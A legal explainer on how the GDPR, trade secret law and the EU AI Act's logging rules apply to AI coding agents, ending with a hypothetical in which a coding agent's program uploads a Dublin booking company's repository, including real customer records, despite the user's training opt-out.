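The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful reason for processing personal data, as well as to describe that processing honestly. US deception law deals mainly with whether the company's description was misleading.

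The regulation divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. An employer that uses a coding agent on its customers' records is normally the controller, and the agent's vendor is normally its processor.

| Duty | Article | What it means for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | The controller may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose |
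| Demonstrable consent | 7(1) | A controller that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it |
| Withdrawal | 7(3) | Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it |
| Protection by default | 25(2) | Without any action by the user, the controller may process only what each purpose needs; this covers the amount collected and how long it is kept |
| Audit of processors | 28(3)(h) | The contract must let the controller, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the processor's compliance |

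Article 25(2) is the hardest of these to reconcile with a program that uploads everything until the user changes a setting. The duty applies to the defaults, so a vendor acting as controller cannot satisfy it just by offering an opt-out.

Consent is one of six lawful bases in Article 6. For example, a company may also process data when this is necessary for a contract with the person, or for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. GitHub relies on legitimate interest for AI development in Europe. An upload without consent is therefore not automatically unlawful, but the company must show that another basis applies, and most bases require the processing to be necessary.

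Where a company does rely on consent, Article 4(11) requires a clear affirmative act, so the company cannot treat people who never opened a settings page as having agreed. Withdrawing consent affects only future processing and does not make earlier processing unlawful, but Article 17 may entitle the person to have the data erased if the company has no other basis for keeping it.

Only the controller has audit rights, so individual subscribers cannot audit a vendor themselves. They can ask the vendor for a copy of the personal data it holds about them under Article 15 of the GDPR, and they can complain to a national data protection authority, which can inspect the company's systems. A company that breaches the basic principles, including data minimisation and the conditions for consent, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

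### Source code without personal data

The GDPR covers source code only where it contains information about identifiable people. A sorting function is not personal data, but repositories often contain personal data because Git normally records a name and email address with every commit, and developers sometimes leave real customer records in test files.

Trade secret law and contracts protect much of the rest. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar test. A company that lets staff use any agent on any account may struggle to meet the third condition, so employers have both legal and practical reasons to restrict which tools can open their code.

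A contract can be simpler to enforce, since it can forbid the vendor from keeping or reusing code whether or not the code is a trade secret. But it protects the customer only to the extent of its wording, so a clause that prohibits training on customers' code would not necessarily prohibit storing it.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

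These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in the sensitive fields the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own EU safety rules. Amendments agreed in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, because software development is not one of the listed fields, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. But the same agent could fall under the employment category if an employer used it to evaluate the performance of its own developers. An agent that only helps to write recruitment software does not become high-risk, although the finished software may be.

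Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require logs to record the recipient of each data transfer or the approval for it. It specifies in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A log could probably comply with the Act and still lack most of what an investigator needs to check consent.

### An upload of customer records with the training opt-out on

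Suppose Lena works for a booking company in Dublin. She has opted out of training in her coding agent's settings and asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent sends two source files to the model. In the background, the program also uploads the whole repository to the vendor's storage, and the vendor keeps the copy for its own debugging. One test file contains the names and telephone numbers of 3,000 real customers. The company's contract allows the vendor to process data only to provide the coding service.

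Several points are settled under the GDPR:

- The customers' details are personal data, and copying and storing them counts as processing even if no model ever trains on them.
- Lena cannot consent on the customers' behalf, so neither her opt-out nor her request to fix the test tells the vendor what they agreed to.
- By using the records for its own purposes, the vendor becomes a controller for that use under Article 28(10) and needs its own lawful basis.
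- The company has duties as well. It has to justify keeping real customer records in a test file, where invented ones would usually do.

Whether the vendor has a legitimate interest in keeping the repository is debatable. Fixing faults in its product is a genuine interest, but the vendor would have to show that it needed 3,000 customers' details to do so, and that people who booked an appointment could reasonably expect their telephone numbers to end up in the repository. Both seem difficult to show. A vendor that uploaded the files to build a search index the company had asked for would have a much stronger case.

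Lawyers could also disagree about whether the upload is a "personal data breach". If it is, the company may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. The definition requires a breach of security that leads to an outcome such as unauthorised disclosure or access. The vendor could argue that its program worked as designed and that no security measure failed. The company could answer that its contract never authorised the transfer.

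The US theories suit Lena better than the customers. She saw the opt-out and could argue that it misled her, which is close to what the users proved in *Rodriguez*. But the setting mentioned only training, and the vendor may have kept that promise. The customers never saw the setting, so they could not have relied on it, even though the uploaded data was about them.

If Lena had used a personal subscription instead, the company would probably have no contract with the vendor and no right to audit it. The vendor could point out that nobody at the company had given it any instructions. The company would also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets, unless it had forbidden personal accounts and tried to enforce the ban.
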